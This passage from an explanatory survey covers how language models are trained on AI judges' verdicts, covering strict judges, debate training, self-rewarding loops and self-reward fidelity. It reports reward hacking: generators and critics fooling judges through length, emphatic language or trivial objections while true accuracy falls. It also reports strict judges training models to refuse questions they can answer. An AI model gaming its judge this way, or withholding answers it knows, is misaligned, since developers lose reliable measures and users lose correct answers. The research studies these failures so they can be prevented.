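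The generators never learned to abstain with a lenient judge, so Yue and Vance made their judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a Qwen3.5 9B judge accepted only 35 per cent of the untrained generator's answers. After 120 training steps with this judge, Llama refused to name 98 per cent of the former states' capitals it had known, including the Roman Empire's, but it still named Kazakhstan's. Among the 750 training questions, Llama had correctly named only twelve capitals of former states, and the judge had rejected eleven of those answers.

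To check that these few verdicts were the cause, the researchers copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. With none of the twelve rejected, Llama refused to name 31 per cent of the unseen former capitals it knew. With four rejected, it refused 85 per cent, and with all twelve rejected, 97 per cent. It still knew them, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital about 95 per cent of the time under the strict judges.

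Neither overall accuracy nor the abstention rate revealed the loss. Random rejections that produced the same abstention rate made generators lose about as many known answers, but those losses were spread over all kinds of question. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because all five were uncertain about former states in the same way.

The judges' knowledge of individual answers hardly carried over to new questions, adding about one right answer per hundred. Yue and Vance also compared the trained generators with untrained ones that wrote 32 answers to each question and abstained where those answers disagreed most. Even generators trained with the correct answers were no better than the untrained ones at choosing which questions to answer. The lack of carry-over may be specific to facts, since learning one country's capital doesn't help with another's, whereas a method of calculation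 applies to many problems. Wang's larger generator did gain from correct rewards in mathematics.

The DeepMind experiments suggest that a judge's weaknesses carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, the generator rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the training problems. For the generator rewarded by the judge, the gap between training and new problems grew only a little. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests this is because the same exploitable errors recur across questions, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. If so, training on a few prompts where the judge can be fooled may affect behaviour on many others.

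### Giving the judge an opponent

Debate training adds a critic that argues against the generator's answer before the judge decides. In DeepMind's version, the generator writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem and the critic writes a short attack on it. A frozen judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it earns a reward of 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. One model plays both roles under different instructions, and only its solutions matter after training.

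The generator was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 67 per cent of the problems, and the generator started slightly below that but soon passed it. When the generator was trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined, while its reward kept rising. Accuracy reached 74.7 per cent with debate, which added a critic, and 77.3 per cent with training on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers, or about 45 per cent.

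Accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* treats as the more important result. On a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, so can't stop there. But part of this stability may reflect slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. The three ordinary runs differed only in their random seeds, so none of them shows how long accuracy would last at the lower rate. The higher peak is harder to explain by slower training, but the evidence for it comes from four debate runs, three ordinary ones and a single run with correct answers.

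Debate also gave the model a new way to fool the judge. In early experiments with no limit on the critic's visible output, the critic wrote at length, won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers fixed this by limiting the visible output to between 50 and 150 words, while leaving the critic's hidden reasoning unlimited. The drawback is that some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain. Even with the limit, the critics often relied on emphatic language and trivial objections.

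With the weakened judge, adding a round for the generator to reply to the critic kept the judge accurate for longer and almost restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. In another test, the researchers trained only the critic and gave it the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. The critic therefore had judging ability that the weaker judge's verdicts didn't reflect.

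Zhou found a simpler remedy for problems with one right answer, which is to have the judge write its own answer before using the generator's. Qwen3 4B accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution in front of it, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to commit to an answer first. If the judge solves a problem independently and accepts only a matching answer, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of false approval therefore satisfies

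$$F \le 1 - s,$$

where $s$ is its own accuracy on the problems the generator got wrong. A judge that can't solve the problem therefore gets little protection.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy eventually collapsed while the evaluator's reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse.

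In their post on the debate experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a policy trained hard enough will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. They want to test debate on tasks without checkable answers, and suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. Liu and colleagues' generators fooled a judge like this, so the test would also need people to read the answers.

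## Self-rewarding training, where the model is its own judge

A frozen judge keeps its weaknesses no matter how much the generator learns. If one model both writes and judges, each round of training also changes the judge. The judge may improve along with the generator, but it may also drift, because nothing inside the loop checks its judgments.

### One round of the loop

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) describes the version of self-rewarding training that most later work builds on. The current model writes four answers to each prompt, then scores each answer out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because scores vary between attempts, the model scores each answer three times and averages the results. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a pair of chosen and rejected answers, unless their scores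 tie. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model starts the next round.

Suppose the model writes four goldfish poems and scores them 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 3.0. Training uses only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring poems. This picks out the largest differences in quality, but also the largest scoring errors. If all four poems were equally good and the scores had normally distributed errors, the highest score would still exceed the lowest by about two standard deviations on average. DPO would treat that pair like any other.

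The reward here is a written verdict, so the convergence guarantees of Fu and colleagues don't apply.

### The first results

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection in which people also ranked the answers, and on 1,630 examples of judging. The collection has no written judgments, so a model fine-tuned on the answers alone wrote reasons and scores. Yuan and colleagues kept those that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. The resulting model, $M_1$, labelled 3,964 pairs of answers to train $M_2$, which labelled 6,942 pairs to train $M_3$.

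| Model | Agreement with human rankings (%) | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | 65.1 | – | – |
| $M_1$, also trained on judging examples | 78.7 | 9.9 | 1,092 |
| $M_2$ | 80.4 | 15.4 | 1,552 |
| $M_3$ | 81.7 | 20.4 | 2,552 |

Judging accuracy rose by 16.6 points, but 13.6 of those came from the examples based on human rankings. The two self-rewarding rounds added the other three points, some of which could be chance because the test set had only 541 examples. However, the rank correlation with the human rankings also rose, from 0.28 to 0.35. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became a better judge because it became better at following instructions in general. But people wrote the test answers, so these figures don't show whether the model became better at judging its own.

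The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long. GPT-4 judged the comparisons with no correction for length, and LLM judges tend to favour long answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from a preference for length shared by the training judge and the test judge, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. In a blind check on 50 prompts, their own preferences showed the same improvement from round to round, but people can also prefer longer answers.

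The model got slightly worse on tests with known answers, which don't depend on a judge's preferences. Between $M_1$ and $M_3$, its score fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent on school mathematics and from 35.5 to 31.9 on Natural Questions. Yuan and colleagues expected little change on such tests because the training prompts had little to do with them.

Other models also contributed to the result. Llama 2 70B Chat wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints to decide when to stop training in each round. No run in the main experiments used $M_1$ to label both sets of pairs. Since $M_2$ agreed with people only 1.7 percentage points more often than $M_1$ did, keeping $M_1$ as the judge might have worked about as well.

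### Repairs to the loop

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University argue that gains from self-rewarding training soon level off because it trains the model only to write answers, not to judge them. They add preference pairs that train the model's judging. The model writes 11 judgments of each answer, and the researchers pick the answer whose scores vary most. The model then acts as a meta-judge, comparing that answer's judgments two at a time, in both orders. The researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results to estimate each judgment's strength, then use DPO to train the model to prefer the strongest judgment to the weakest.

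The researchers also controlled for length. If the best answer scored 4.5 and the worst 2.5, then with a tolerance of 20 per cent of the gap, they treated answers scoring 4.1 or more as equally good and those scoring 2.9 or less as equally bad. They used the shortest good answer as the chosen one and the longest bad answer as the rejected one.

Llama 3 8B Instruct went through four rounds of training. With length control but no meta-judge, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose to 26.9, 30.4, 34.9 and 35.5 per cent in successive rounds. With the meta-judge, the figures were 27.9, 32.7, 35.5 and 39.4 per cent. Both final models wrote answers of almost the same length, so length doesn't explain the four-point difference between them.

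Oddly, though, the lead was only 0.6 points after three rounds, and most of it appeared in the fourth, which trained only the writing in both versions. The benefit of a better judge could appear late, but chance could also explain much of the lead, because AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of up to 1.8 points. A GPT-4 model graded the answers and also served as the standard for how well the model judged its own answers, so both measures depend on GPT-4's preferences.

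Like any model that checks its own work, a meta-judge is more likely to catch slips than misconceptions. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared biases among the unsolved problems of this approach.

*CREAM* (2024) reduces the influence of unreliable labels. It compares how successive versions of the model rank the same answers. The more the rankings agree, the more weight it gives to ordinary DPO over DPO with the labels reversed. This is the soft-label loss from Constitutional AI, with the weight on the ordinary label replacing the labeller's probability. At a weight of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the preferred answer's implicit reward is 1.39 higher than the other's, and at 0.5 it is lowest when the two are equal.

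The evidence for this repair comes from five tests with known answers, so it doesn't depend on a test judge. The table gives averages over the five tests, calculated from the published scores for Llama 3.

| Method | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, implicit reward as the score | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Self-rewarding, prompted verdict as the score | 80.2 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
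| CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 |

Prompting the model for its verdict, as in the original method, made the model worse on average, while *CREAM* improved it by about three points. But agreement between versions of the model measures only stability, so a wrong label that every version agrees on keeps its full weight.

As a model improves, nearly all its answers get high scores, and the chosen and rejected answers become alike. The DPO step points in the direction

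$$\nabla\log\pi(y_c|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r|x),$$

so when the two answers are nearly the same, the terms almost cancel. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) restores the contrast by taking rejected answers from an earlier version of the model and chosen ones from a later version. Using the earlier version alone already brought substantial gains, and the full method beat ordinary self-rewarding on every model tested.

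Those results come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where language models do the grading. They should be interpreted carefully because the pairs contrast an old version's style with a new one's. If answers have been getting longer, the older ones will tend to be short, and training on the pairs will teach the model to write longer answers, whatever the verdicts are based on.

A model can also raise its reward by agreeing with itself. If the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample matches it, training favours the model's most probable answer, right or wrong, much as sharpening does. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained this way on 64 multiple-choice questions, mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. Every run collapsed when the bonus for exploring other answers was small, and none did when it was larger.

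Co-rewarding, a method that Zhang, Zhu and others published in 2026, targets this problem. According to *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), they attribute collapse to a "self-consistent illusion". Their method takes the reward either from agreement across questions or from a teacher that changes slowly, a compromise between a frozen judge and one that changes fully every round.

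According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematics. A single score for a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong, so in this method the model judges individual steps instead.

### How accurate the model's own labels must be

Zhu and colleagues measured what all these repairs try to protect, self-reward fidelity, or how well a model judges the answers it currently writes. With $o$ for the oracle's score and $r$ for the model's own, both between 0 and 1, it is

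$$\mathrm{SRF} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\big].$$

For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the share of the model's own answers on which it agrees with the oracle.

Most of their experiments use questions from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. An answer counts as safe if it refuses a harmful request, or if it answers a harmless one without giving dangerous information. GPT-5 was the oracle, and answer quality is the share of answers it judged safe. GPT-5 is from a different family than the models in training, and safety is a narrower standard than general helpfulness. Both facts make it less likely that a stylistic bias shared by the judge and the trained models affected the scores.

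A judge can have high fidelity without being useful for training. If it approves every answer, its fidelity equals the answer quality, because it is right only about the good answers. Llama 3.1 8B started with an answer quality of 89.9 per cent and a fidelity of 84.8 per cent, so it agreed with GPT-5 less often than a judge that approved everything would have. Its verdicts were still more useful for training, because a judge that approves everything gives no reason to prefer one answer to another.

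To find out how much fidelity matters, Zhu and colleagues changed the first-round labels by known amounts. They flipped some correct labels to lower fidelity and corrected some wrong ones to raise it. They then ran three rounds of self-rewarding training with the same model and settings.

Llama 3.1 8B improved from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent when trained on its own unaltered labels, and reached 95.6 per cent when enough of the wrong labels were corrected. Flipping 5 per cent of the correct labels lowered the initial fidelity to 80.6 per cent and cut the gain to 0.3 points. Flipping 10 per cent lowered fidelity to 76.3 per cent, and quality fell by 6.1 points. Flipping 15 per cent lowered fidelity to 72.1 per cent, and quality fell by 13.3 points. At 17.0 per cent fidelity, only 11.6 per cent of the final answers were safe.

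The smaller Llama 3.2 3B declined without any flipping. Over three rounds, its answer quality fell from 88.6 per cent to 45.4, and its fidelity fell from 71.8 per cent to 44.4. The two final figures are almost equal, as one would expect of a judge that approves nearly everything. The model improved only when the researchers first corrected about 30 per cent or more of its wrong labels. *CREAM* reduced the decline but didn't prevent it, and the model ended at 56.4 per cent.

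Good initial answers were therefore not enough to prevent a decline. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3 4B started with an answer quality of only 62.4 per cent but a fidelity of 89.4, and its answer quality rose to 69.6. This comparison crosses tasks and model families, so it can't establish a rule, but it is consistent with the flipping experiment. Zhu and colleagues also found that changing the training prompts alone can cause the same kind of decline.

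A developer needs few oracle labels to estimate fidelity. In repeated samples from one trained model, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.0 points with 32 labels and 1.1 points with 256. Llama 3.1 8B went from a slight gain to a large loss over a range of about eight points, so a few hundred labels would be enough to locate a model within that range. However, the range differs between models and tasks, so a developer would also need trial runs to find it.

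### What happens when the judge stops changing

Wrong labels would harm a generator even if its judge never changed. To separate that harm from the effect of the loop, Zhu and colleagues ran a second version in which the original model remained the judge. Both versions started with the same update on the same flipped labels. After that, each generator wrote new answers every round, and the only difference was whether the current model or the original one judged them.

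The table gives changes in answer quality in percentage points. The first-round figures come from subtracting the later changes from the published totals.

| Initial fidelity (%) | First round, shared | Rounds 2 and 3, judge updated | Rounds 2 and 3, judge frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6 | +1.9 | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 76.3 | +1.1 | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 72.1 | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0 | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

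At 76.3 per cent fidelity, the first round improved the answers despite the flipped labels. The damage occurred only in later rounds, and only when the judge changed. A developer who checked answer quality after one round would not have detected a problem.

The mild effect of the first round fits the earlier arithmetic on noisy labels. Suppose a judge is right 72.1 per cent of the time on good and bad answers alike. When it rates a good answer and a bad one differently, it puts them in the right order about 87 per cent of the time. The real errors may be less evenly spread. Training can tolerate many errors for one round, but it tolerates them less well when they also make the next round's labels worse.

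Shared weights make this possible. If $L_{\text{judge}}$ measures the model's errors as a judge and $g$ is the gradient that trains its answers, a small step of size $\eta$ changes those errors by about

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{judge}},\, g\rangle.$$

A training step that improves the model's writing also improves its judging when the two gradients point in similar directions. If wrong labels make $g$ oppose the judge's gradient, the step makes the judge worse. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a single small step and leave a proof of collapse over many rounds to future work.

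They also used the idea to protect the judge. Before each round, they found the directions in weight space that most affect the model's verdicts on 16 fixed answers, then halved the part of every update that lay along them. With this filter, Llama 3.2 3B ended at 84.4 per cent instead of 45.4, still below where it began. The filter removes good changes as well as bad ones. In an ordinary run with Llama 3.1 8B, about 45 per cent of what it removed would have improved the judge, and 40 per cent would have made it worse.

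The run without flipped labels comes closest to isolating the benefit of updating the judge during training. Llama 3.1 8B reached 92.2 per cent with an updated judge and 91.5 per cent with a frozen one. The updated judge agreed with GPT-5 on 91.1 per cent of the final model's answers, while the frozen judge agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8 per cent of the answers from the model it had trained. The judge therefore seems to have improved, but the answers scored only 0.7 points higher, and single runs can't show whether so small a difference is real. Safety was already near its ceiling, so a harder task might leave more room for improvement.

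*J-Zero* (2026) argues for updating the judge, because a fixed reward model may limit how far a model can improve. It trains three roles in turn. A challenger writes tasks on which the judge gives the solver low scores, the solver learns to raise those scores, and the judge learns from preference pairs built inside the loop. The concern is justified in long runs, where generators have repeatedly learned to fool fixed judges. Three rounds may be too few for that to happen, so the frozen judge's advantage in these experiments might not last. But a judge that learns only from pairs made inside the loop can also drift, unless something outside it decides which answer in a pair is better.

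### Self-judging with outside references

Some methods called self-rewarding use outside information. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the self-rewarding baseline learned to judge from scores that Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote. The researchers kept only the scores that agreed with existing preference labels. Any gain in that baseline therefore depends partly on a larger model and on whoever supplied the labels.

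Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately brought in outside information in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They had DeepSeek-V3 answer 60,000 instructions, which cost about $40, and trained a smaller model to imitate those answers. In the second stage, the smaller model wrote five answers to each instruction and compared every pair, using DeepSeek-V3's answer as a reference. They then trained it with DPO on the best and worst of the five. For comparison, they repeated the second stage once without references and once with ArmoRM, a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model.

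| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitating DeepSeek-V3 | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then own verdicts, no references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then own verdicts, with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then ArmoRM's verdicts | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

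Unlike many studies of AI feedback, this design includes a control model that only imitates the stronger one. Self-judging without references added another 12 to 16 points to the control's score, and references added two to six more. With references, training on the model's own verdicts worked about as well as training on ArmoRM's. The model labelled all its pairs before the DPO stage began, so the judge was in effect frozen and the result covers a single round.

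Reference answers help weak judges most. With GPT-4o's answers as references, Llama 3 8B's agreement with human preferences rose from 72.3 to 77.5 per cent, while Llama 3.1 70B's hardly changed. The gain also depends on how fully the prompt explains how to use a reference. Across 11 judges, GPT-4o's references raised average agreement from 72.3 to 74.0 per cent with an older prompt that doesn't explain this, and to 79.1 per cent with fuller instructions. With the older prompt, references that the judges wrote themselves raised it to 73.3 per cent.

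A judge's own answer is more useful when a question has one right answer. In experiments on school mathematics, Zhou also trained the generator on verdicts from a judge that had to commit to its own answer first, and the rate of false approvals stayed at zero. An open-ended request has no single right answer, so a judge that compares other answers with its own may reward its own style.

GPT-4 models graded both benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used. The AlpacaEval scores correct for length, and the judging prompt also discouraged wordiness, so length is a less likely explanation here than in the 2024 experiments. Other shared preferences could still explain the result. The graders rate DeepSeek-V3's answers very highly, so a model that learns to prefer similar answers also learns to write ones that the graders rate highly.

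A test with weaker references, written by GPT-4o mini, makes this harder to dismiss. Using these references when Llama 3 8B judged its own answers raised its AlpacaEval score by only 1.8 points but its Arena-Hard score by 16.6. The Arena-Hard grader was GPT-4o, a close relative of GPT-4o mini. A preference for answers from its own model family may have contributed to the gain, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a model that only imitated GPT-4o mini did no better on Arena-Hard than one that imitated DeepSeek-V3. Human comparisons of the models trained with and without references would show how much of either gain reflects better answers.
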